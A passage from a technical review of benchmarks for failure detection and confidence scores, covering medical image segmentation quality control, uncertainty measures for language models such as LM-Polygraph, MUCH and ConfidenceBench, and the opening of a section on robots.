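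Other methods don't use the pixel map. Quality regression trains a second network to predict the Dice score from the image and its segmentation. Mahalanobis distance uses the segmentation network's internal features, as it does for classifiers. Another method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, on expert outlines. It gives a low score to any segmentation that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

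### Pairwise Dice between ensemble members

The method that did best is also one of the simplest. Each of the five networks in an ensemble segments the scan, and the confidence score is the average Dice score over all pairs of segmentations:

pairwise Dice = sum of the Dice scores of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Five networks make 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs. Suppose four of them draw nearly the same outline, with a Dice score of 0.95 between any two, while the fifth marks something else and scores 0.30 against each of the others. Six pairs score 0.95 and four score 0.30, so the pairwise Dice, which is the average over all ten, is 0.69, compared with 0.95 if all five agreed closely. The calculation doesn't use an expert outline.

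Pairwise Dice also avoids much of the problem with large organs, because it divides the overlap by the size of the outlines. If two networks disagree only about the outermost ring of the square organs, their Dice score is correctly lower on the small organ (0.78) than on the large one (0.95).

The table gives a selection of the AURC results, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five training splits. Lower is better.

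| Method | Brain | Heart | Prostate | Covid | Kidney | Brain 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, average entropy | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Single network, forest with simple features | 12.3 | 13.1 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| Single network, quality regression | 11.5 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Single network, Mahalanobis distance | 15.3 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 28.5 | 15.1 | 13.3 |
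| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 16.6 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Ensemble, forest with simple features | 11.5 | 12.5 | 36.5 | 25.4 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Ensemble, variational autoencoder | 22.5 | 19.3 | 25.8 | 37.4 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The ensemble with pairwise Dice had the lowest AURC on all six datasets. Zenk and colleagues write that its lead over a single network with average entropy can exceed 0.1 on the Covid and kidney data. In their averages, the difference is 0.125 for Covid but 0.077 for kidney.

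The lead comes partly from the ensemble and partly from the pairwise Dice score, in proportions that vary by dataset. On the kidney data, replacing the single network with an ensemble lowers AURC from 16.1 to 14.3, and then replacing average entropy with pairwise Dice lowers it to 8.4, so most of the gain comes from the score. On the prostate data, nearly all of the gain comes from the ensemble. Switching to pairwise Dice there lowers AURC from 23.4 to 23.0, which is less than the variation between training splits.

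Average entropy was close to useless for identifying bad segmentations in the kidney data. For a single network, its rank correlation with the actual risk was 0.02. Leaving out the borders or using windows helped on some datasets, but the window method made the Covid results slightly worse.

A hospital that can't train five networks could use dropout with pairwise Dice, which needs only one. This method ranked second overall, with an AURC 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than the ensemble's on the table's scale.

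Zenk and colleagues repeated the ranking with the normalized surface distance to check whether pairwise Dice wins because the benchmark also defines risk with Dice. This metric measures how close the two boundaries are instead of how much the outlines overlap. The order of the methods barely changed, except that Mahalanobis distance sometimes came first on the Covid data.

Mahalanobis distance was the best method on most datasets at telling shifted scans from familiar ones, but it was not among the best at catching bad segmentations. The same pattern appears in image classification.

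### The drop on the prostate data

On the prostate scans, every score learned from the training cases did worse than average entropy. With a single network, average entropy had an AURC of 27.3, compared with 38.8 for the forest with simple features and 40.9 for the forest with radiomics features. The forests' estimates were almost unrelated to actual segmentation quality, although both forests had beaten average entropy on the other five datasets.

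Zenk and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small, with only 21 training and 5 validation cases per split. The shift probably also contributed, since all but six of the 92 test scans came from other institutions. Some of them showed an endorectal coil, a receiver placed inside the patient, which was absent from the training scans. Segmentations often failed completely on these images, and a forest trained on predictions for familiar scans will have had few such failures to learn from. But the ensemble members' segmentations of these images tended to differ, so pairwise Dice could still flag the failures without any training.

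### Limits and code

Ensemble members can also make the same mistake. In one kidney case, the networks marked tissue beyond the kidneys as well as an additional kidney. Pairwise Dice was high because they agreed on the wrong region, so this would have been a silent failure. The score can also be far from the true Dice score, as in one Covid example, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a pairwise Dice of 0.9 means a Dice of 0.9 against an expert's outline. The hospital would have to set its threshold using scans with expert outlines.

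Zenk and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They could not include every recent method, because many papers come without code. They wrote their own versions of the methods they did include, tuned them only lightly, and could not reproduce published results exactly because shared data and reference code were lacking. Their quality regression omits a step that other groups use to balance good and bad segmentations in training, which may weaken it. The Covid and prostate sets combine data from groups that may have drawn outlines by different rules, in which case some of the "errors" are differences between experts. The results also contradict earlier studies on similar brain-tumour data, which found dropout better than ensembles, and the reason is unclear.

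Zenk and colleagues promised in their preprint to link to the code once a journal had accepted the paper. The abstract of the journal version (2025), in *Medical Image Analysis*, states that the framework is available to the community, as does Zenk's thesis.

### ValUES: taking an uncertainty method apart

Kahl and colleagues, at the same centre, address a wider question. They divide an uncertainty method into four parts: the network architecture, the way of producing predictions, the measure of uncertainty for each pixel, and the way of combining these pixel values. They hold the architecture fixed, vary the other three, and test the combinations on five tasks, including failure detection.

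Much of the study concerns two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image, such as a blurred border, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned. With an ensemble, the usual formula is

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give a pixel a 50% chance of being tumour, each has an entropy of 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50%, but each network has zero entropy and the mutual information is 0.69.

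This separation worked on artificial images of spheres and cubes but much less reliably on real ones. For failure detection, the epistemic measure did best on lung nodules and the aleatoric one on street scenes, where the researchers had randomly swapped some class labels. Anyone choosing a score would therefore have to test both on their own data.

Ensembles almost always produced the best predictions for failure detection. Test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of an image, did nearly as well with less computation. Stochastic segmentation networks, which learn to produce several plausible outlines, were excellent at reproducing disagreement between experts but poor at finding failures. The best way of combining pixel scores changed even within one dataset. For example, when the texture of lung nodules shifted, the threshold average did better on familiar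 cases and the window did better on shifted ones.

The *ValUES* code is public, but the benchmark has only one medical dataset with real scans, cut into small cubes around single nodules. It also leaves out methods that score an image directly and does not include pairwise Dice among its ways of combining predictions. Zenk and colleagues did not test augmentation. Pairwise Dice between the predictions for augmented copies of an image would be an obvious and easy method to test.

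### QU-BraTS: a score that a team could exploit

*QU-BraTS* (Mehta, Filos and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate contest for uncertainty that the brain-tumour segmentation challenge BraTS held in 2020. Fourteen teams segmented three overlapping tumour regions in 166 test patients and gave each voxel an uncertainty from 0 to 100. The contest aimed to let a doctor review only the uncertain voxels, so it did not require a score for the whole scan.

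The organisers removed all voxels above an uncertainty threshold, computed the Dice score on the rest, and repeated this as they lowered the threshold. Dice alone would reward a team for removing almost everything. They therefore also tracked the share of correct tumour voxels and the share of correct healthy voxels that each threshold removed:

score = (area under the Dice curve + 1 − area under the removed-tumour curve + 1 − area under the removed-healthy curve) ÷ 3

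The last term, which covers healthy tissue, matters because Dice ignores healthy voxels that a network labels correctly. The team Alpaca treated low tumour probability as high uncertainty, so it marked all healthy tissue as uncertain. It ranked first without this term and seventh with it.

The winning team, SCAN, found a different weakness. It treated every voxel it had marked as tumour as certain and gave uncertainties only to the rest, because this raised its score. Suppose a network finds 90 tumour voxels correctly, misses 10, and wrongly marks 10 healthy ones. At one threshold, system A removes the 10 misses but keeps the 10 false alarms. Its Dice score rises from 0.90 to 0.947, it loses no correct tumour voxels, and its overall score is about (0.947 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.982. System B removes all 20 errors along with 9 correct tumour voxels. Its Dice score is 1, but its overall score is lower,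 at (1 + 0.9 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.967.

Mehta and colleagues call this a flaw, since a network that never assigns uncertainty to its tumour predictions will mark too much tissue as tumour with full confidence. They suggest separate curves for precision and recall, so that a team would have to flag both false alarms and misses.

The contest also could not separate good uncertainty estimates from good segmentation, because every team used its own network. The two rankings did differ, though, and teams that tied for 13th place in segmentation came second, fifth and sixth in uncertainty. The test included no deliberate distribution shift. The scoring code is public, but access to the test scans ended with the challenge.

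### The Shifts challenge on multiple sclerosis

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) builds its test around a shift in where the scans come from. The task is to find the lesions that multiple sclerosis leaves in the brain's white matter. Thirty-three training scans come from France and the Netherlands. The shifted scans come from Ljubljana (25, for development) and Lausanne (74, for the final test). Privacy rules keep the Lausanne scans hidden, so researchers submit their program to a public leaderboard. Keeping the scans hidden also makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

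Malinin and colleagues use a normalized Dice score that removes the effect of lesion volume. With the standard Dice score, the same network tends to score higher on patients with more lesion tissue. For example, a network that misses 3 voxels and wrongly adds 3 scores 0.997 on a lesion of 1,000 voxels but 0.70 on a lesion of 10.

They measure uncertainty with an error-retention curve. Starting with the most uncertain voxels, they replace the network's labels with the expert's and record how much error remains. The area under this curve, R-AUC, is low if the network makes few errors or if its uncertainty is highest where it makes them. The figures below are percentages.

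| Baseline | Normalized Dice, familiar | Normalized Dice, Lausanne | R-AUC, familiar | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single | 67.6 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net, ensemble of five | 68.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| U-Net, dropout runs | 61.8 | 50.1 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| UNETR, ensemble of five | 71.4 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

U-Net is the standard convolutional network for medical image segmentation, and UNETR replaces part of it with a transformer. All four baselines lost more than ten points of normalized Dice on the Lausanne data, but the UNETR ensemble was far better than the others at detecting its own errors.

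The dropout runs had a better R-AUC than the single U-Net in Lausanne, although they segmented worse. The better R-AUC is an advantage only if an expert corrects the uncertain voxels. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, and that it is unclear how to show doctors voxel-level uncertainty without distracting them.

Zenk and colleagues prefer risk-coverage curves to error-retention curves because a confident bad prediction has little effect on a retention curve once the ground truth has replaced most of the other predictions. But the generalized risk behind AUGRC follows the same idea as the retention curve, and in the AUGRC paper Traub, who also co-wrote the Zenk paper, considers the lower weight on such predictions an advantage.

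Other researchers have reused the lesion data. *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (2022) pools the 33 in-domain test scans with the 25 from Ljubljana so that its retention curves cover more kinds of error. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) uses the released U-Net to test a confidence score for whole segmentations. Scoring whole segmentations is closer to the decision in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark.

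### Quality control without an expert outline

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried other ways to judge a segmentation when no expert outline exists. *In search of truth* (2025) evaluates how closely AI models for segmenting anatomy agree with one another. Comparing separately built models naturally extends pairwise Dice, but models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (2025) applies generative models to the problem. *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge* (2026) presents SegAE, a model that rates segmentation labels on CT images and has not yet been extended to other kinds of scan.

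*Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression* builds on quality regression by predicting both the accuracy of a segmentation and how uncertain that prediction is. A hospital could then reject a scan whose predicted accuracy is high but very uncertain. This addresses the kind of failure that Zenk and colleagues saw on the prostate data, provided that the uncertainty estimate is reliable on unfamiliar scans.

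Some scores need no training at all. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) rates dental segmentations on 500 test samples with fixed weights:

quality = 0.40 × confidence + 0.40 × boundary sharpness + 0.20 × connectedness

A separate penalty applies to regions of an unrealistic size. Fixed weights can't overfit a small training set, but the resulting score doesn't measure whether the network has marked the right tooth. If a segmentation of the wrong tooth scored 95 for confidence, 90 for sharpness and 100 for connectedness, its quality would be 94 out of 100. The size penalty would not reveal the mistake if the two teeth were about equally large.

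## Testbeds for language models

A language model produces text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so it can word the same correct answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may write "Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and both are right. A testbed for language models therefore needs a correctness rule, which compares each answer with a reference answer and produces the failure label. The rule sometimes mislabels answers, and those errors can change which confidence score ranks best.

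### Rules for judging an answer

Exact match works for multiple-choice letters and numbers but is too strict for sentences, so many studies use word overlap instead. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Recall divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference, precision divides it by the length of the answer, and F1 combines the two. If the reference is "Canberra", the six-word answer above has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, this correct answer counts as a failure.

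Overlap can also be far too lenient. If the reference is "the drug is safe for children" and the model writes "the drug is not safe for children", the F1 is 0.92.

Other rules compare numerical representations of the two texts, or have a second language model judge whether they agree. AlignScore is a model trained for this kind of comparison, and a general-purpose model can also do it with a suitable prompt. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, checked seven such rules against human judgements of 450 answers, with four annotators for each. The judging models agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required every word of the reference. However, a model can get full marks under that ROUGE-L rule by listing several answers, such as "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne", if one of them is correct.

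The F1 version of ROUGE-L and one of the representation-based rules depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied with the task and how wordy the answers were. Published studies have used ROUGE-L cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0.

### Four kinds of confidence score

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the sequence probability, the closest equivalent of the softmax baseline. The sequence probability falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and a six-token answer scores 0.53. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it is the same for both answers.

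Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If three of five answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the version that counts the answers in each group gives an entropy of 0.67. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. DegMat uses the average similarity over all pairs of answers, as pairwise Dice does for segmentations.

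Researchers can also prompt the model to output its confidence as a percentage. In a variant called P(True), they prompt it to classify its own answer as true or false and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the score. Finally, they can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input.

Sampling and stated confidence need only the model's text. Sequence probability needs the token probabilities, and a probe needs labelled examples and access to the network.

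### LM-Polygraph

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced an open Python library that provides many of these scores through one interface, so that developers can add them to an existing language-model program. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, extended it into a benchmark with nearly 30 methods. They list whether each method needs access to the model's internals, how much computing time and memory it requires, and whether it needs training data. They also mark which methods can score a single claim within a longer text.

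| Task | Data | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | CoQA (conversations about a passage), TriviaQA | AlignScore |
| Multiple choice, school mathematics | MMLU, GSM8K | Accuracy |
| Translation into English | French and German texts | AlignScore and COMET, a translation measure |
| Summaries | XSum news articles | AlignScore and ROUGE-L |
| Fact-checking | Biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian | GPT-4 labels each claim |

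Most of the experiments used two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. For scores that need only text, the researchers used versions of these models trained to follow instructions, along with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model.

The benchmark also includes methods for converting a raw score into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the expected quality of the answer. The recommended method fits a rising curve to labelled examples, which improves calibration and keeps the answers ranked in the same order.

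### The prediction rejection ratio

AlignScore grades an answer instead of calling it right or wrong. Turning the grade into a failure label would require a cut-off, so Vashurin and colleagues use a metric that accepts grades, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They withhold the least confident answers one after another and record the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with two others, one for random withholding and one for a perfect ordering, known as the oracle:

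PRR = (area for the score − area for random) ÷ (area for the oracle − area for random)

A perfect score gets 1 and a random one gets 0 on average. A score that does worse than random gets a negative value.

Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, from most to least confident.

| Answers kept | Average quality, this score | Average quality, oracle | Average quality, random |
|---|---|---|---|
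| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The PRR is (0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.75.

With right-or-wrong labels, PRR is one minus the normalized AURC, so it has the same drawbacks. It removes most of the effect of accuracy and gives extra weight to the most confident errors. The ten scans from the earlier example have a PRR of 0.21.

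Some researchers stop the curve early because nobody would withhold every answer. Stopping at 50% in the example would leave only the first three rows and lower the PRR to 0.56, so PRR values computed with different limits are not comparable.

### What LM-Polygraph found

The best score depended strongly on output length. The table shows PRR for the two open models on all tasks except fact-checking, with AlignScore as the quality measure. Lengths are in characters.

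| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

SAR combines token probabilities with agreement between samples and gives less weight to words that matter little to the meaning. For short answers, Vashurin and colleagues recommend sequence probability and similar scores that take little compute. For long answers, they recommend agreement between samples. They criticize many studies for leaving out sequence probability, which is hard to beat on short answers. Image classification studies have similarly neglected softmax scores.

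Answer length varies with the task, so the table doesn't prove that length itself makes the difference. Reference answers average three or four tokens in the multiple-choice and open-question datasets, about 30 in translation and summaries, and 129 in school mathematics. A score might do badly on summaries because they are hard to judge, rather than because they are long.

P(True) was mostly no better than chance, which Vashurin and colleagues think may be because the models were too small to predict whether their own answers were correct. On multiple-choice questions, stated confidence did much better, and with GPT-4o-mini it beat the other text-only methods.

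The fact-checking test works on single claims. Comparing whole samples doesn't help because another sampled biography may not mention the same fact. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) replaces individual tokens with the model's own alternatives and checks whether the claim's meaning changes. A choice between two birth years therefore affects the score much more than a choice between "born" and "was born". CCP had the best failure AUROC for every model and language except Chinese, where P(True) matched it, but the values were modest, from 0.61 to 0.74. GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of English claims and 89% in the other three languages.

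### A bias that the rule and the score share

On news summaries, a score called conditional PMI performed much better than all the others when ROUGE-L measured quality, but not when AlignScore did. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that a limitation of ROUGE-L caused the difference. Santilli and colleagues explain how the rule for judging correctness can cause this kind of result.

The rule's errors pull the measured failure AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method if they are unrelated to the confidence score, but can systematically favour or penalise the score if they are related to it. Answer length is the clearest case, since ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark long answers wrong and sequence probability tends to give them low confidence.

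Suppose, for example, that a model gives three short answers and three long ones, and that in each group two are right and one is wrong. A confidence score that is high for short answers and low for long ones has a true failure AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. If the correctness rule marks every long answer wrong, the measured AUROC of this score rises to 0.88. A score that gives all four right answers the same high value and both wrong ones a low value has a true AUROC of 1.00, but its measured AUROC under the same rule is only 0.75.

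Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight confidence scores with seven correctness rules on four question-answering datasets and four models. Length alone was a competitive score under the overlap and representation-based rules but came last under the judging models. The relative performance of sequence probability, perplexity and probes also changed greatly with the rule. Santilli and colleagues think length bias may explain why *LM-Polygraph* ranked sequence probability so highly in its original tests, which used ROUGE-L. The later benchmark relies mainly on AlignScore, whose grades did not depend on length, so this objection applies much less to its results.

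A judging model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the same model also supplies the confidence scores, its judgments and scores may share the same errors. A judge may also rate a certain writing style higher, and that style may correlate with high stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. Including answer length as a baseline would be an easy extra check.

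### MUCH: saved probabilities for single claims

Testing a new score based on token probabilities usually means running the language models again. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by providing 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German, with 24 logits for every token. Each question is factual and has its answer on a known Wikipedia page. Four small open models from the Llama, Ministral and Gemma families answered every question twice, at different levels of randomness.

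Answers average about 25 tokens, so the whole set has roughly 3 million logits, or about 12 MB at 32 bits each. The logits are enough for computing sequence probability, an approximate entropy, or CCP, which uses only ten logits per token, but not for probes or for scores that use the network's attention weights. Two answers per model are also too few for most measures of agreement.

Dentan and colleagues also replaced the language model that usually splits an answer into claims with a program that starts a new claim at punctuation marks and common words such as "the". The program always splits a given answer the same way and takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers. But many of its "claims" are fragments that make little sense alone, so the researchers had to give CCP eight tokens of context on each side.

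GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled each claim as correct or incorrect, using extracts from the Wikipedia page. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim. This made the labels more reliable, with chance-corrected agreement between two people rising from 0.80 on a sample taken before the filtering to 0.92 on a sample taken after it.

But the filter also made the test less like real use. It removed a quarter of the answers and 39% of the claims. The counts imply that the removed answers averaged 8.5 claims, against 4.3 for those that stayed. (The paper gives 5.3 for the removed answers, but that is the average before filtering.) Users probably most need a warning about long answers with debatable claims.

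CCP again did best, with a failure AUROC of 0.772, but it took 124% as long as writing the answers. Token entropy reached 0.737 and took almost no extra time. Neither is good enough to rely on. At a threshold where 80% of its warnings are right, CCP catches fewer than a quarter of the wrong claims.

### ConfidenceBench: stated confidence on private questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they have not published. The test, called ConfidenceBench, has four types of question: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, finding a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right, and went through the whole set three times.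 One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The main metric is the Brier score for two outcomes, right and wrong, where lower is better. It reflects accuracy as well as confidence. The last column of the table shows accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score a model would get if it stated its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
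|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models, Gemini and Claude, tied on the Brier score. Accuracy accounted for more of Gemini's result, while Claude's confidence added more information. The volunteer's confidence added the most information. Flash-Lite would have scored far better by giving the same confidence every time.

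ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different yardstick, the 0.1875 expected from random guesses at 25% confidence, and report that five models did worse. That baseline is hard on some of the weaker models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.191 with an accuracy of 67.3%, which is better than the 0.220 it would have got with constant confidence.

How refusals are scored also affects the ranking. Some models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. The average Brier penalty for a refusal is therefore 0.1875, much smaller than the penalty for a confident mistake. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so its respectable Brier score of 0.133 partly reflects its refusals.

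### Leakage, closed models and withdrawal

A company that gathers training text from the internet may collect public test questions along with their answers. A model that has memorised them will be right and confident, and its confidence will look more trustworthy than it would be on new questions. ConfidenceBench guards against this by keeping its questions private. As a result, outsiders can't look for ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, and in a set of 200, each mistake changes accuracy by half a percentage point. The questions are also not completely secret, because the researchers had to send them all to the companies that run the models.

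MUCH is public, but leakage into later training data harms it less because its model answers are already fixed. A newly trained confidence score could still have learned the published labels.

Open models allow every type of score, while many commercial services return only text. Testing only on open models would leave out many of the systems people use. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, compared text-only scores on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table below shows the failure AUROCs for the largest model. The agreement column shows the best of three methods on each dataset, which slightly favors agreement.

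| Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, multiple choice | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| Search queries | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| Short obscure facts | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

Stated confidence did better on multiple choice, as in LM-Polygraph, and agreement between answers did better on obscure facts. A simple classifier that combines the agreement scores with the model's record on the most similar labelled questions had the highest AUROC in 11 of 12 model-dataset pairs. Someone with a few thousand labelled questions can therefore get a better confidence score without access to the model's internals, though measuring agreement still requires 21 answers per question.

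Another drawback of basing a benchmark on closed models is that their owners can change or withdraw them. If that happened to a model in ConfidenceBench, nobody could repeat its result or try a different prompt. The same risk applies to closed models used as judges. LM-Polygraph's fact-checking test needs GPT-4 to label each new set of biographies, and a replacement judge might label them differently. MUCH also used commercial judges, but it saved their labels and named the exact versions. Because of this risk, saved outputs are more valuable for language models than for image classifiers, whose weights researchers can usually keep.

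### Several right answers, and unclear questions

A low confidence score may mean that the model doesn't know the answer, but it may have other causes. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) contains 539 sets of three related questions, written to separate these causes. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", has several. The third lacks a necessary detail, so only a request for clarification counts as correct.

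One evaluation used the LM-Polygraph library to test 16 confidence scores on five models, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows the average prediction rejection ratio (PRR), calculated with at most 75% of answers withheld.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
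| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every score got worse in both harder settings. Scores were too low when a question had several equally good answers. A model that knows four such answers may give each a probability of 0.25, and its repeated samples will disagree, so it looks as if it doesn't know the answer. Scores were too high when a question was unclear, because the models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one reading and often kept to it.

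Semantic density, which combines probability with agreement, was the best score for ordinary questions but not for either of the harder settings. A benchmark with only questions that have one right answer would have favoured it. The performance of stated confidence varied widely between models, with a PRR on ordinary questions of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The result for unclear questions depends on what counts as a failure. A user who asks a vague question may be happy with a sensible guess, and counting such guesses as correct would penalise these scores much less.

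### Reasoning and multi-step tasks

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores with and without written reasoning on TriviaQA, GSM8K and the programming problems in HumanEval. They report that the task and the setting affect how well a score works. DegMat and a related measure of agreement did best overall, and sequence probability came next in the tests without reasoning. The ranking averages seven metrics, three of which measure calibration, so it doesn't reflect failure detection alone.

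Some of the answer-only results are of little use for judging the scores. On GSM8K, most scores for the smallest Qwen3 model had an AURC of about 98%, which implies that only about 2% of its answers were right. Even a perfect ranking of those answers would have had an AURC of about 90%. Yet stated confidence and P(True) have listed AURCs of 87%, with failure AUROCs of only 55% and 37%. They were probably tested on different, more accurate answers, perhaps because their prompts changed how the model responded. If so, comparing them with the other scores has the same flaw as comparing image classifiers that make different errors.

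In a task with many steps, one mistake can make later steps wrong. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, trained a Llama model on GSM8K and on CoQA conversations, which average 13.5 questions. The model answered 81% of individual CoQA questions correctly, but only 16% of conversations had no errors. They then compared giving the whole response one confidence score with scoring each step separately and using the lowest score to decide whether to flag the response. The table shows failure AUROC.

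| Score | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the text | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Self-certainty, from token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as outside judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |

Scoring by step helped all four methods on CoQA but made two of them much worse on GSM8K. Mavi and colleagues think self-certainty suffered on GSM8K because a calculator's output replaced parts of the model's own text. Some of the gain on CoQA may come from length, since a longer conversation has more chances to contain an error, and the lowest of many scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. A baseline that only counted the steps would show how much length contributes.

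Multi-step tasks also raise the question of whether a right answer with wrong reasoning is a failure. In 60 of 879 GSM8K test cases, the model reached the right answer through a faulty step, so checking only the final answer would count all 60 as successes. In one of them, the model made up two people's ages, but its answer was still right because the question asked only for their sum. The trained classifier flagged 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole solution.

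A probe can detect an error in a model's input without predicting whether the model will answer wrongly. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to recognise the altered problems. The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 on all five model variants, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, because a model sometimes recovers. Outlier detection and failure detection in images differ in a similar way. Mavi and colleagues trained their probe on whether the responses were correct, which is probably much of the reason it did better.

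Stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in the arithmetic problems either. The models' confidence ratings clustered at two extreme values, and the share of wrong answers was about the same at both. Goel and colleagues also tried using the probe's warnings to correct the models as they worked. Telling a model to recheck its work made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected wrong ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling several continuations and keeping the one the probe scored as least like an error corrected four answers and made no right answers wrong.

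## Testbeds for robots and video recognition

A test of failure detection for robots has to score how early an alarm comes as well as whether it is correct. An alarm raised while a robot arm is losing its grip on a cup can still prevent the failure, but one raised after the cup has broken is nearly useless, even though it is correct.

Most of the robots in these tests use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. During each attempt at a task, called a run, the detector produces many scores for a single outcome, so the researchers have to decide how to combine them, as in multi-step language tasks.

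### SAFE: one score per step

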